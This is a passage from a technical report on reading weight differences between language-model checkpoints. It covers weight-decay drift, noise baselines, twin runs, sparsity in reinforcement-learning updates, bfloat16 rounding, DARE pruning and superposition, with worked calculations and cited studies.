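| Python code | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer run | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Instructions and answers | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 1,920 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Preferences between answers | 570 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If every weight had a perfectly consistent gradient, the norm for the instruction data would be about 350. The longer of the two code runs took 2.7 times as many steps as the shorter one, but its norm was only 1.6 times as large, which is the square root of 2.7. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the norm grew slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps.

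The number of steps and the learning rate predict the norm of ΔW to within about 20% for all six Qwen runs, so the norm is a very poor measure of how much a model learned. These figures don't prove that the differences are nearly all noise. A signal that levels off once the model fits the data could also grow this slowly, and the real noise is smaller than the formula predicts because successive gradients in real training partly cancel.

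### Why weights keep turning

Over a long training run, decay and noise interact. Consider the weight vector of one hidden unit, with C entries, and suppose its gradients are pure noise. Each step of decay reduces the squared length of the vector by about 2ηλ|w|², and each random update increases it by about η²C. A long vector shrinks and a short one grows until the two effects balance, at

|w|² = ηC / 2λ

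Kosson and his co-authors call the resulting state rotational equilibrium. The length has settled, but the updates continue, and each one turns the vector by roughly its own length divided by the vector's:

η√C / √(ηC / 2λ) = √(2ηλ)

For η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the rotation is 0.0077 radians (0.44 degrees) per step. Adam's averaging of recent gradients makes each step about 0.23 times as large at the usual setting, but it also makes successive steps point in similar directions, so the vector turns just as far in the long run.

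After 33,000 such steps, decay has left (1 − 0.00003)³³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the starting vector. Random updates have restored its length, but in directions almost at right angles to the original. The cosine between the old vector and the new one is therefore about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. The length of the difference is

√(2 − 2 · 0.37) ≈ 1.12

times the length of the vector itself. A reader comparing the two checkpoints would find a change larger than the weights, although the network had learned nothing.

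This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Noise dominates the gradients, which are independent from step to step.
- The updates are, on average, at right angles to the weight vector.
- The learning rate is constant, and so is the typical size of the gradients.
- The vector has already reached its equilibrium length when the count starts.

Kosson and his colleagues first checked their formulas on a single layer with random inputs and random gradients, and the predictions were accurate. They then trained an image classifier (ResNet-50) and a GPT-2-sized language model with normalised weight vectors, and in both the average turning per step converged to the predicted value. The predictions were less exact but still reasonable for ordinary GPT-2, because its gradients had a small, steady component along the weights that partly counteracted the decay.

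Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) test this more indirectly in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They dropped weight decay for the main weight matrices and instead fixed each matrix's norm and the length of each update. Trained this way with the Muon optimiser, models of up to 1.2 billion weights reached the same loss on fewer tokens than with weight decay. This fits the idea that decay mainly controls how fast the weights change direction. It also suggests that a change in a matrix's norm reflects the training settings more than the text. They describe their noise model as idealised, since it ignores the average gradient, which drives the learning.

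*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) disputes the view that noise keeps the weights from shrinking. In its experiments on transformers similar to Llama 3, updates at right angles to the weights contributed very little to the weight norm. Something else must then balance the decay, and the obvious candidate is a steady outward push along the weight vector.

An outward push can greatly reduce how far the weights turn. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) analyzes this case for the query matrices of attention layers. If a steady fraction c of each update points outward, and c is much larger than √(2ηλ), the weights settle at a larger norm and turn by only about ηλ/c per step. With c = 0.1 and the same settings as before, that is 0.0003 radians. Random turns of this size add up to about 3 degrees over 33,000 steps, compared with 68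 degrees without the push. Since the effect of noise can vary this much between models, measuring it is safer than assuming the formula applies.

### Dating a feature from checkpoint differences

Drift makes it hard to tell when a model learned a feature by comparing checkpoints from a training run and looking for the interval in which the weights moved most. At the equilibrium just described, two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differ by about 24% of the weight norm even if the loss is flat. Kosson and colleagues point out that the equilibrium comes from the geometry of the updates and doesn't depend on whether the loss has converged.

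Learning-rate schedules also change the distance between checkpoints. Suppose the rate falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ near the end of training. The weights keep their old norm at first, but each update is a tenth as large, so movement over 1,000 steps drops from 24% to about 2.5% of the norm. On a plot of the distance between checkpoints, the model would appear to settle down, whatever it was learning at the time. If the lower rate lasted for several hundred thousand steps, the weights would shrink to their new equilibrium norm, and movement over 1,000 steps would rise again to about 8% of the norm.

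Real runs seldom hold the learning rate steady long enough for the weights to reach equilibrium. Kosson and his co-authors found that weights fall out of equilibrium late in training because they can't shrink fast enough to follow the schedule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training as continuous adaptation towards a moving target, even with an optimiser designed to keep weight norms stable. Gradient size is no better as a measure of training progress. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm under AdamW tends towards √(2λ/η), where λ is the weight decay, η is the learning rate, and both norms are adjusted for Adam's rescaling. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 therefore raises the target ratio tenfold, so gradients grow near the end of training without any new learning.

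The noise is much less of a problem when the direction of the learned change is already known. For a unit with 4,096 inputs, the 24% movement comes to only about 0.4% of the norm along any one direction, assuming the noise is spread evenly. If learning a feature added 5% of the norm along one known direction, the total distance would rise only from 24.3% to 24.8%, but the movement along that direction would be 13 times the typical noise. The direction must come from a source other than the checkpoint difference being dated, such as a later checkpoint in which the feature is well established. A simpler option is to test each checkpoint for the behaviour.

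### When shrinkage is part of the learning

Shrinkage sometimes matters. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples early on but answers new ones correctly only much later, often after thousands of steps in which the training loss barely changes. A common explanation is that the network first memorises the examples and gradually develops a general rule that produces the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then gradually removes the memorised solution, and the network comes to rely on the general rule.

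With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which are plausible settings for such an experiment, decay reduces an unsupported weight to 5% of its value in 3,000 steps. A weight of 0.5 that helped store a memorised answer would fall to 0.025. Its entry in ΔW, −0.475, would come entirely from decay, but that change would still be part of the removal of the old solution.

Adam's updates stay large enough to counteract weight decay even when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, so the weight norm settles above zero. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) relates the grokking delay to this equilibrium, which Kosson and his colleagues described.

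A zero entry in ΔW can also be misleading, because gradient updates may have offset weight decay. Suppose a weight is 0.5 both before and after a stretch of training in which decay alone would have reduced it to 0.19. Its entry is zero, but the gradient updates left it 0.31 higher than decay alone would have, which usually means the network was still using it. After a long run, a weight the network stopped needing can therefore have a larger entry than one that training maintained.

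### Removing the predictable part

To subtract the shrinkage, a reader multiplies together the factors (1 − η_tλ) for all the steps between the two checkpoints, using the learning rate η_t at each step. The product is s, and the remainder is

W_T − sW₀

This remainder contains both the signal and the noise, including any gradient that only counteracted the decay. Given the grokking example, it makes sense to keep the shrinkage term and examine it separately.

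Correcting for weight decay hardly matters in a short fine-tune. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink a weight of 0.02 by 0.00002, about a fifteenth of the typical noise. Over a long stretch of pre-training, this shrinkage can be one of the largest parts of ΔW. Over an entire pre-training run, s is often close to zero, so W_T − sW₀ is nearly the same as the final weights.

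The decay can be observed directly in some models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines copies of the language model Pythia-160M trained with different random seeds. Some rows of weights belong to tokens so rare that the rows never received a gradient during training. Between the first step and the final checkpoint, these rows changed only by a scaling factor, as the formula predicts. If the same decay applied to the other weights, this factor estimates s without requiring the training settings. The method works only for models with separate tables for input and output tokens, because in a shared table the output side sends a gradient to every token's row at every step.

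Without such rows, one can estimate s by choosing the value that brings sW₀ closest to W_T. If the signal points along the starting weights, the estimate will absorb some of it. Gradient flow would conserve the scales of units and the bases inside attention heads, but in practice they also drift. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) shows that for plain stochastic gradient descent, gradient noise and weight decay jointly determine where the weights settle along these directions.

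### Averaging nearby checkpoints

Averaging several checkpoints from around the same time seems like an easy way to reduce noise. *The Butterfly Effect* notes that an average of networks from one training run can work as well as the original networks or better, as long as no loss barrier separates the originals. A reader could therefore average ten checkpoints from around the earlier date and ten from around the later one, then subtract the earlier average from the later.

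How much noise averaging removes depends on how quickly the noise changes. In directions where the loss rises steeply, gradients soon push the weights back after each random step, so checkpoints taken some distance apart have nearly independent errors, and averaging ten of them removes about 90% of the squared noise. In flat directions, only weight decay pulls the weights back, which takes roughly 33,000 steps at the settings used above. Ten checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart therefore share most of their noise, and averaging them removes only about 9% of the squared noise. The remaining noise lies mostly in these flat directions, where it has little effect on the loss, so the averaged model works well even though ΔW is still noisy.

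### Comparing with a random matrix

Another approach is to look for structure that independent noise would be unlikely to produce. If every entry of an m × n matrix is independent noise with standard deviation σ, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest singular value will be close to σ(√m + √n). Any singular value of ΔW well above this level needs another explanation.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with noise of 0.0003 per entry, the limit is about 0.04. A single direction of strength 0.04, spread evenly over all the entries, changes each one by only 0.00001, about one-thirtieth of the noise. An SVD can therefore detect a pattern that is coordinated across the whole matrix but too faint to see in individual entries.

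Altaf measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights, and every weight difference had tens or hundreds of singular values above the limit. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruction fine-tune, the strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the squared norm on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices of the same shapes.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a direction carries signal. Gradient noise is concentrated too, because it is a sum of outer products of error signals and layer inputs, and those inputs share many directions. Altaf's most concentrated updates came from the Wikipedia text with its words shuffled, from which a model can learn little beyond how often each word occurs. Even the difference between two OLMo 2 checkpoints that turned out not to share a starting point exceeded the random baseline by about as much as a real fine-tune did.

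Independent noise seems to be far more harmful than the noise of actual training. Post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 59.5% to 64.5%. When Altaf replaced the post-training update with a random one of the same size, accuracy fell to about 4%. Training corrects random steps that hurt the loss, but a random update has had no such correction.

### Training twins

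A better way to estimate the noise is to run the same training again from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order. After removing the shrinkage, the two differences are

ΔW_A = S + N_A and ΔW_B = S + N_B

where S is the shared signal and N_A and N_B are noise. If the noise parts are at right angles to each other and equally large, the cosine between the two differences is

|S|² / (|S|² + |N|²)

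which is the shared fraction of the squared norm. A cosine of 0.36, for example, would mean that 36% of each difference repeats. In the average of two such twins the share rises to 53%, and in the average of eight it rises to 82%. Subtracting one twin from the other cancels S and leaves only noise, which has the structure of real training noise and makes a more realistic baseline than a random matrix.

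The twins should differ only in the order of the data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separately varied the data order and the random starting weights of an added output layer. Each alone produced almost as much variation in performance on held-out validation examples as both together, so changing both would mix two effects. The twins also need the same learning rate. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* that a tenfold increase in learning rate substantially changed the update's direction (a cosine of about 0.55 with the original) and only tripled its norm.

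Twin pre-training runs take a lot of compute, and they may not share much if they split early. *The Butterfly Effect* found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, even with the same data in the same order. The weight changes that such twins don't share may hold knowledge that each run stored differently, so it would be wrong to discard them as noise. Twins that branch from a later checkpoint are more useful because training is steadier by then, although *The Butterfly Effect* also found that more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable in some language models.

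### How much repeats across seeds

Altaf's experiments come closest to measuring this for ordinary fine-tuning. Altaf repeated several fine-tunes with a new random seed and compared the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of directions and random sets score 0.02 to 0.04, the overlap was:

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
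| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |

The strongest directions repeat far more than expected by chance, but most of the 16-dimensional space they span still changes from run to run. The measured overlap probably underestimates what twins trained on the same data would share, because each new seed also drew a new data sample. It also covers only the strongest directions. The weaker ones, which together hold most of the squared norm, may repeat much less.

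On Qwen, much of the weight change that repeats across runs isn't specific to the data. Fine-tunes on unrelated text overlap almost as much as repeats on the same kind of text. In Altaf's preference training, the update overlapped by 0.28 with a second run on real preferences and by 0.27 with a run in which half the preference labels were swapped at random, leaving no overall preference to learn. Comparing twins can therefore show what a training procedure reliably does to the weights, but we need a control fine-tune to tell which part of that comes from the behaviour of interest.

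LoRA fine-tunes can look even less repeatable, though noise has little to do with it. Nikolich and his co-authors trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with two seeds. The cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Between seeds, the strongest output direction of each matrix agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but the strongest input direction hardly agreed at all (0.07).

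The cause is LoRA's matrix A, which starts at random and changes little. In plain gradient descent with A held fixed, a token with error signal e and input x changes B by e(Ax)ᵀ, and so changes BA by

e(Ax)ᵀA = exᵀ(AᵀA)

This is the full update exᵀ with its input side multiplied by AᵀA, which keeps only the few random directions spanned by the rows of A. These directions differ between seeds. The error signal e on the output side is unchanged, which is why the output directions agree across seeds.

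The two seeds had nevertheless led to much the same solution, since blending their updates didn't raise the loss. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports the same pattern in models fine-tuned to predict brain activity. Across 15 seeds, the average cosine between LoRA updates was 0.026, but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. LoRA twins should therefore start from the same A matrix, or the comparison will mostly measure the random choice of input directions.

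There is little other published evidence. A clean experiment would fully fine-tune a large language model several times, changing only the order of the data, and report how much of the entire weight difference repeats. Altaf's repeats also changed the data and used models with at most half a billion weights, and the LoRA results depend heavily on A. The proportion of ΔW that would repeat in a second run is still unknown for models with many billions of weights.

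## Measuring how widely the change is spread

Even if two checkpoints shared coordinates and all the drift were removed, their weight difference would still be hard to inspect, because training usually spreads what the model learns across tiny changes to a great many entries rather than a few large ones. The effect of these changes depends on how they combine.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. Suppose an output unit has 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, and each of its weights changes by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, in either direction. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output rises by 4,096 · 1/4,096 = 1. If the signs are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only 64/4,096, or about 0.016.

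The same thing happens in a whole matrix. Suppose each row and each column of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a sign, and each entry is the product of its row's sign and its column's sign, divided by 4,096. This matrix has rank one, meaning that it consists of a single pair of directions, and its only non-zero singular value is 1. A second matrix, filled with random numbers of the same typical size, has a largest singular value of about 128/4,096, or 0.03, by the random-matrix formula. The two matrices have the same norm, but the first can change the layer's output 32 times as much.

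A four-by-four version shows how alike they look:

```
    rank one             scrambled

  1  -1  -1   1       -1   1  -1  -1
  1  -1  -1   1       -1  -1  -1   1
 -1   1   1  -1       -1   1   1   1
  1  -1  -1   1        1   1  -1   1

   strength 4           strength 2
```

Each matrix contains eight 1s and eight −1s, so a single entry isn't enough to tell them apart. In the left matrix, every row is either the first row or its negative. In the right matrix, all the rows are perpendicular, so it has four singular values of 2. For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the left matrix gives (4, 4, −4, 4) and the right one gives (−2, 2, −2, 2).

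Sorting the entries by size doesn't help either. The entries of the rank-one matrix are all the same size. Among 16.8 million normally distributed random numbers, the largest is about 5.5 times the typical size by chance, so a list of the biggest changes may contain only noise.

### What the usual summaries measure

Since nobody can read the entries one by one, people summarise them. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, define two of the common measures. The relative change is the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the original weights:

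ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

The effective rank estimates how many directions take part in the change. Divide each singular value σᵢ of ΔW by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

One non-zero singular value gives an effective rank of 1, and four equal ones give 4. The two-by-two difference at the start of this report, with singular values 6.7 and 2.2, has an effective rank of about 1.75.

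Two other common measures are each layer's share of the total squared change and the fraction of weights that did not change.

The next table shows some of these measures for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices above and for their sum, assuming the original weights have a typical size of 0.02.

| | Rank one | Noise | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Largest singular value | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
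| Share of squared norm in the strongest direction | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Effective rank | 1 | about 3,300 | about 3,100 |

Like the plain norm, the relative change doesn't show whether a change is a learned pattern or noise, and it can make a strong pattern look negligible. If the original matrix were random, its largest singular value would be about 2.6. A change with only 1.2% of the original's norm would then be more than a third as strong as the original's strongest direction.

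A less obvious weakness of effective rank is that many weak directions can mask a strong one. In the last column, one direction holds half the squared norm, yet the effective rank is almost as high as for pure noise, because thousands of weak noise directions together outweigh it in the sum of singular values. A high effective rank is therefore poor evidence that the network learned something complicated. Reporting the share of the squared norm held by the strongest few directions as well would reveal this pattern.

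### How spread out real differences are

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a code model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers. Both started from the same checkpoint and were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version was rewarded for programs that passed tests on small inputs, and the other only for programs that passed every test, including tests with large inputs on which slow programs run out of time.

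The top ten singular values held only 10 to 19% of the squared norm of each layer's change between these two models. The top ten of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would hold about 1%, so the change is more concentrated than noise, but the top ten directions still leave out more than four-fifths of it. Part of this spread is probably noise, since the difference between two runs contains the noise of both.

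The change was also nearly even across layers. Each of layers 2 to 63 held close to 1.6% of the total, the share expected from an equal division among 64 layers. The effect on behaviour was far less even, so a layer's share of the change did not indicate how much it affected behaviour. Zheng and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the two models and counted the programs that exceeded their time or memory limits. Exchanging the first and last quarters of the network made hardly any difference. Exchanging layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced about half of the shift in behaviour, and exchanging layers 16 to 47 produced all of it.

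*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines a fine-tune and its base instead: the general model Gemma-3-4B-IT and its medical descendant MedGemma-4B-IT. The text-processing part of the model has 238 matrices, and the change reached all seven kinds of them:

| Matrices | Relative change | Share of squared norm in top 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 37% | 14% |
| Attention key | 37% | 14% |
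| Attention value | 34% | 10% |
| Attention output | 34% | 12% |
| MLP gate | 26% | 3% |
| MLP up | 24% | 3% |
| MLP down | 37% | 4% |

The MLP changes had an average effective rank of about 2,170, out of a possible 2,560. The audit describes the update as broad but structured. Its behavioural tests also didn't trace the medical gains to any one family of matrices.

A layer or component's share of the squared change needs to be compared with its share of the weights. In a second pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, the MLP matrices held 87.8% of the squared change, but they also hold 87.4% of the weights, so they changed about as much as the average. In the Gemma pair, attention held 35% of the squared change with only 17% of the weights, so its weights moved more than average. Averages also depend on which parts of the model they include. The relative change of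 Gemma's query matrices is 37% in the text part alone but about 250% when the average includes the image encoder.

Turkoglu and colleagues measured vision models and models of satellite and weather data. MLP changes had a higher effective rank than attention changes in all 38 combinations of model and dataset that they tabulated. Effective rank also depended on the task. For the weather model Aurora, the effective rank of the MLP changes was 14% of the maximum after further training at the original resolution and 76% after adapting the model to forecast on a finer grid. The relative change was 6% in the first case and 24% in the second, so the update that spread over more directions was also much larger.

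Fine-tunes made with LoRA look quite different because a setting chosen before training limits the rank of the weight change, whatever the task. If the factors B and A have rank 16, their product BA has at most 16 non-zero singular values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training then adjusts 131,072 numbers, but BA can still change all 16.8 million entries.

Some evidence suggests that useful changes need few directions, even when full fine-tuning uses many. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze the singular vectors of a pretrained model and trained only a small block of coefficients that rescale and mix the leading ones. The method trained only 0.2% as many numbers as the model has weights, but it performed about as well as other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on a standard set of language-understanding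 tasks. The result shows that a low-dimensional solution exists for those tasks. Full fine-tuning may still find a different solution, or the same one obscured by noise.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to offer an exception to all this spreading. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after this stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. At least 68.5% of the weights were unchanged in every model, and in one model 96% were. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged. (Their definition of reinforcement learning also includes methods such as DPO, which train on pairs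 of better and worse answers.)

If only 5% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model change, that is still 350 million numbers, too many to inspect individually. Mukherjee and his co-authors found the changed weights scattered fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices. The updates also had almost full rank, between 99.2 and 99.8% of the maximum.

A sparse change can have full rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of the entries, yet the change has rank 4,096 because each changed entry connects a different input to a different output. LoRA changes nearly every entry, but only along a few directions, so the change has low rank. Exact rank also counts every nonzero singular value, however tiny, so rounding the entries of a rank-one change is usually enough to give it full rank.

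Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had played any part in training. They repeated two training runs from the start with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or slightly better. In one model 94.0% of the weights matched the original to within 0.00001, and in the other 90.5% did. Every weight matched to within 0.0001, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In these models' number format, neighbouring values below 0.016 are less than 0.0001 apart, so small weights can differ and still count as matching.

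The set of weights that changed was also partly repeatable. Across two runs with different random seeds, 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

### How rounding hides small changes

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and a smaller change may round back to the old value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that an update must exceed about 1/256 of the weight to change the stored value, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02.

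Reinforcement learning changes weights very little at each step. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, far below the threshold. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models this way, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed exactly the same, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient.

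The small steps usually aren't lost, because training software keeps a more precise float32 copy of each weight, adds the updates to that copy and rounds it to bfloat16 for each run through the network. With a consistent gradient, a weight of 0.02 would cross the threshold after about 26 steps. Some setups save memory by leaving out the float32 copy, so every step below the threshold is lost. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, conjecture that without this copy, the fraction of weights that move is proportional to the learning rate. In their fine-tunes of a one-billion-weight Llama model, the part of the intended improvement that survived rounding grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate before levelling off.

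A rough calculation suggests how much rounding could explain. Over 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 whose gradient is pure noise would wander about 0.00006 from its starting value and have about an 80% chance of staying within 0.00008 of it. Over 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁵, a more typical rate for supervised fine-tuning, it would wander by the 0.0003 calculated earlier, and the chance would fall to about 20%. These percentages are fairly close to the measured ones, even though the calculation assumes nothing about what either kind of training teaches.

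Counting unchanged weights with a fixed tolerance can miss changes to small weights. A weight of 0.0001 could change by nearly 10% and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a relative tolerance that amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. On a newer set of models, it found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its lowest figure is now much lower and comes from a small model trained for over 3,000 steps.

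Zhu and his co-authors also raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite another group's finding that training entirely in float32 also removes it. The sparsity therefore depends on number format and learning rate, and is not a reliable guide to which weights the task needed.

### Why some weights move and others don't

Mukherjee and his co-authors offer a different explanation: the training text resembles what the model already writes, and a model needs little correction on sentences to which it already assigns high probability. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Gradient clipping and a penalty for diverging from the original model, which are both meant to keep a model close to its starting point, made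 almost no difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without).

These results are hard to weigh against the rounding explanation because several of the comparisons use public checkpoints that may also differ in learning rate and number of steps. Familiar text could reduce the number of weights with a consistent gradient, and rounding would then hide the changes to the rest. An experiment that varied only the text, with the same learning rate and number of steps, would help separate the two explanations.

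Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but they argue that it doesn't explain where the visible changes land. Their account has three parts:

1. Each step of reinforcement learning may alter the model's outputs only slightly, which limits the size of the weight change.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the change away from the principal directions, the strongest singular directions of each matrix, where small movements would disturb the model most.
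3. Rounding hides the smallest changes.

To test the second part, they approximated each matrix using its strongest singular directions and called the weights with the largest entries in this approximation "principal". The weights that visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance, and with small weights more. Five runs from the same base model changed many of the same weights, despite using different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance.

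Rounding alone might produce much of this pattern. Smaller weights need less change to show a difference after rounding, and the same weights start small in every run from the same base model. Principal weights are probably larger than average, so they would more often appear unchanged even if training updated all weights equally.

Another of their experiments has the same problem. They rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of some layers without changing the model's function, then trained it. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. Zhu and his co-authors conclude that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But a rotation also changes which entries are small, so we would expect a similar result if rounding were the cause. The experiment does show that the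 list of changed weights depends on the coordinates.

Experiments that freeze some weights during training provide stronger support. When Zhu and his co-authors trained only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, the model followed nearly the same course as with all weights free. It learned much more slowly when they trained only the top half of principal weights. Rounding could also contribute to this, though it seems less likely to explain the whole result.

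Singular vectors offer a test that doesn't depend on individual entries. Zhu and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the leading singular vectors, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. The size of the update may explain much of this difference. In the fine-tunes that Yu and his co-authors studied, the main predictor of whether the leading directions survived was how small the change was relative to the original weights. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical rotations for the two kinds of training in a preliminary study of two models learning a card game. The evidence that reinforcement learning follows a special off-principal path is suggestive, but would be more convincing if the comparisons used updates of the same size.

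### What an unchanged weight means

A weight that looks unchanged in a bfloat16 checkpoint may still have moved during training, either by less than the threshold or by more before returning to its starting value. In one run, Mukherjee et al. found that about 8% of the weights had visibly changed and then returned.

The model may also depend heavily on a weight that didn't change. The weight's original value may already suit the new task, and a change to another weight can alter its effect by changing the input it multiplies.

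If a weight looks unchanged only because it was rounded to bfloat16, the hidden movement has no effect on the outputs of a network that runs in that format. Someone who has only the released bfloat16 files therefore isn't missing anything that affects the model's behaviour. The more precise copy of the weights does matter for studying the history of training, but developers rarely release it.

### Dropping most of the difference at random

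If learned changes are patterns spread over whole matrices, a random sample of the entries should be enough to preserve them. *Language Models are Super Mario*, a 2023 paper about merging several fine-tunes into one model, showed this with a method called DARE ("drop and rescale"). DARE deletes each entry of the weight difference with probability p, divides the surviving entries by 1 − p and adds the result back to the base model. For ordinary supervised fine-tunes, deleting 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries hardly affected performance.

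The rank-one example shows why. With p = 0.9, each entry of size 1/4,096 becomes either zero or ten times as large. The average stays the same, so the deletion acts like adding random noise with a typical size of 3/4,096 per entry. A random matrix with entries of that size has a largest singular value of about 0.09, while that of the original pattern is still 1.

| Entries deleted | Strength of the pattern | Strength of the added noise |
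|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.99 |

Rescaling is essential. Without it, deleting 90% of the entries would reduce the pattern's strength to 0.1.

By the same calculation, the method should fail when 99.9% of the entries are deleted, because the noise is then as strong as the pattern. It should also fail when the weight differences are large, because the noise grows in proportion to them and disturbs the base model more. The DARE paper reported that the method stopped working for models that had undergone long further pre-training, whose weights had moved by up to about 0.03 instead of a few thousandths. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) likewise traced DARE's failures to very high deletion rates and to weight differences with a large mean or variance.

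DARE deletes entries at random, and keeping a different random tenth would have worked about as well. In the rank-one example, one entry contributes 1/4,096 of the change in one output, so deleting it would have almost no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour. Even a large entry in a typical fine-tuning difference is therefore very weak evidence about what the model learned.

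## Why one entry of the difference serves many features

Even if a reader removes the noise and finds a few strong directions in ΔW, linking them to particular features is still hard because networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and so do the connections between them. When training strengthens one connection, it also changes many others, and these side effects look no different in ΔW from the change that was needed.

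### Storing more features than dimensions

When an input contains several features, the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones along directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, along directions pointing to the corners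 of a pentagon.

When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if features rarely occur together, and a ReLU can remove small or negative readings. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension n. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones.

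### Virtual weights and how they change

Let d_j be the direction of feature j in a layer's input, and r_i the direction of feature i in its output. The strength of the connection from j to i through the matrix W is called a virtual weight:

U_ij = r_iᵀ W d_j

If training changes W by ΔW and the feature directions stay where they are, the virtual weight changes by

ΔU_ij = r_iᵀ ΔW d_j

The change in a virtual weight is a sum over all entries of ΔW. The entry in row k and column l contributes its value times coordinate k of r_i times coordinate l of d_j. Feature directions generally have no zero coordinates, so each entry of ΔW contributes to the change in every virtual weight.

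Now suppose the loss would fall if the connection from feature b to feature a were stronger by ε. The simplest update that does this is ΔW = ε r_a d_bᵀ, with all directions of length one. Its effect on any other connection is

ΔU_ij = ε (r_i·r_a)(d_b·d_j)

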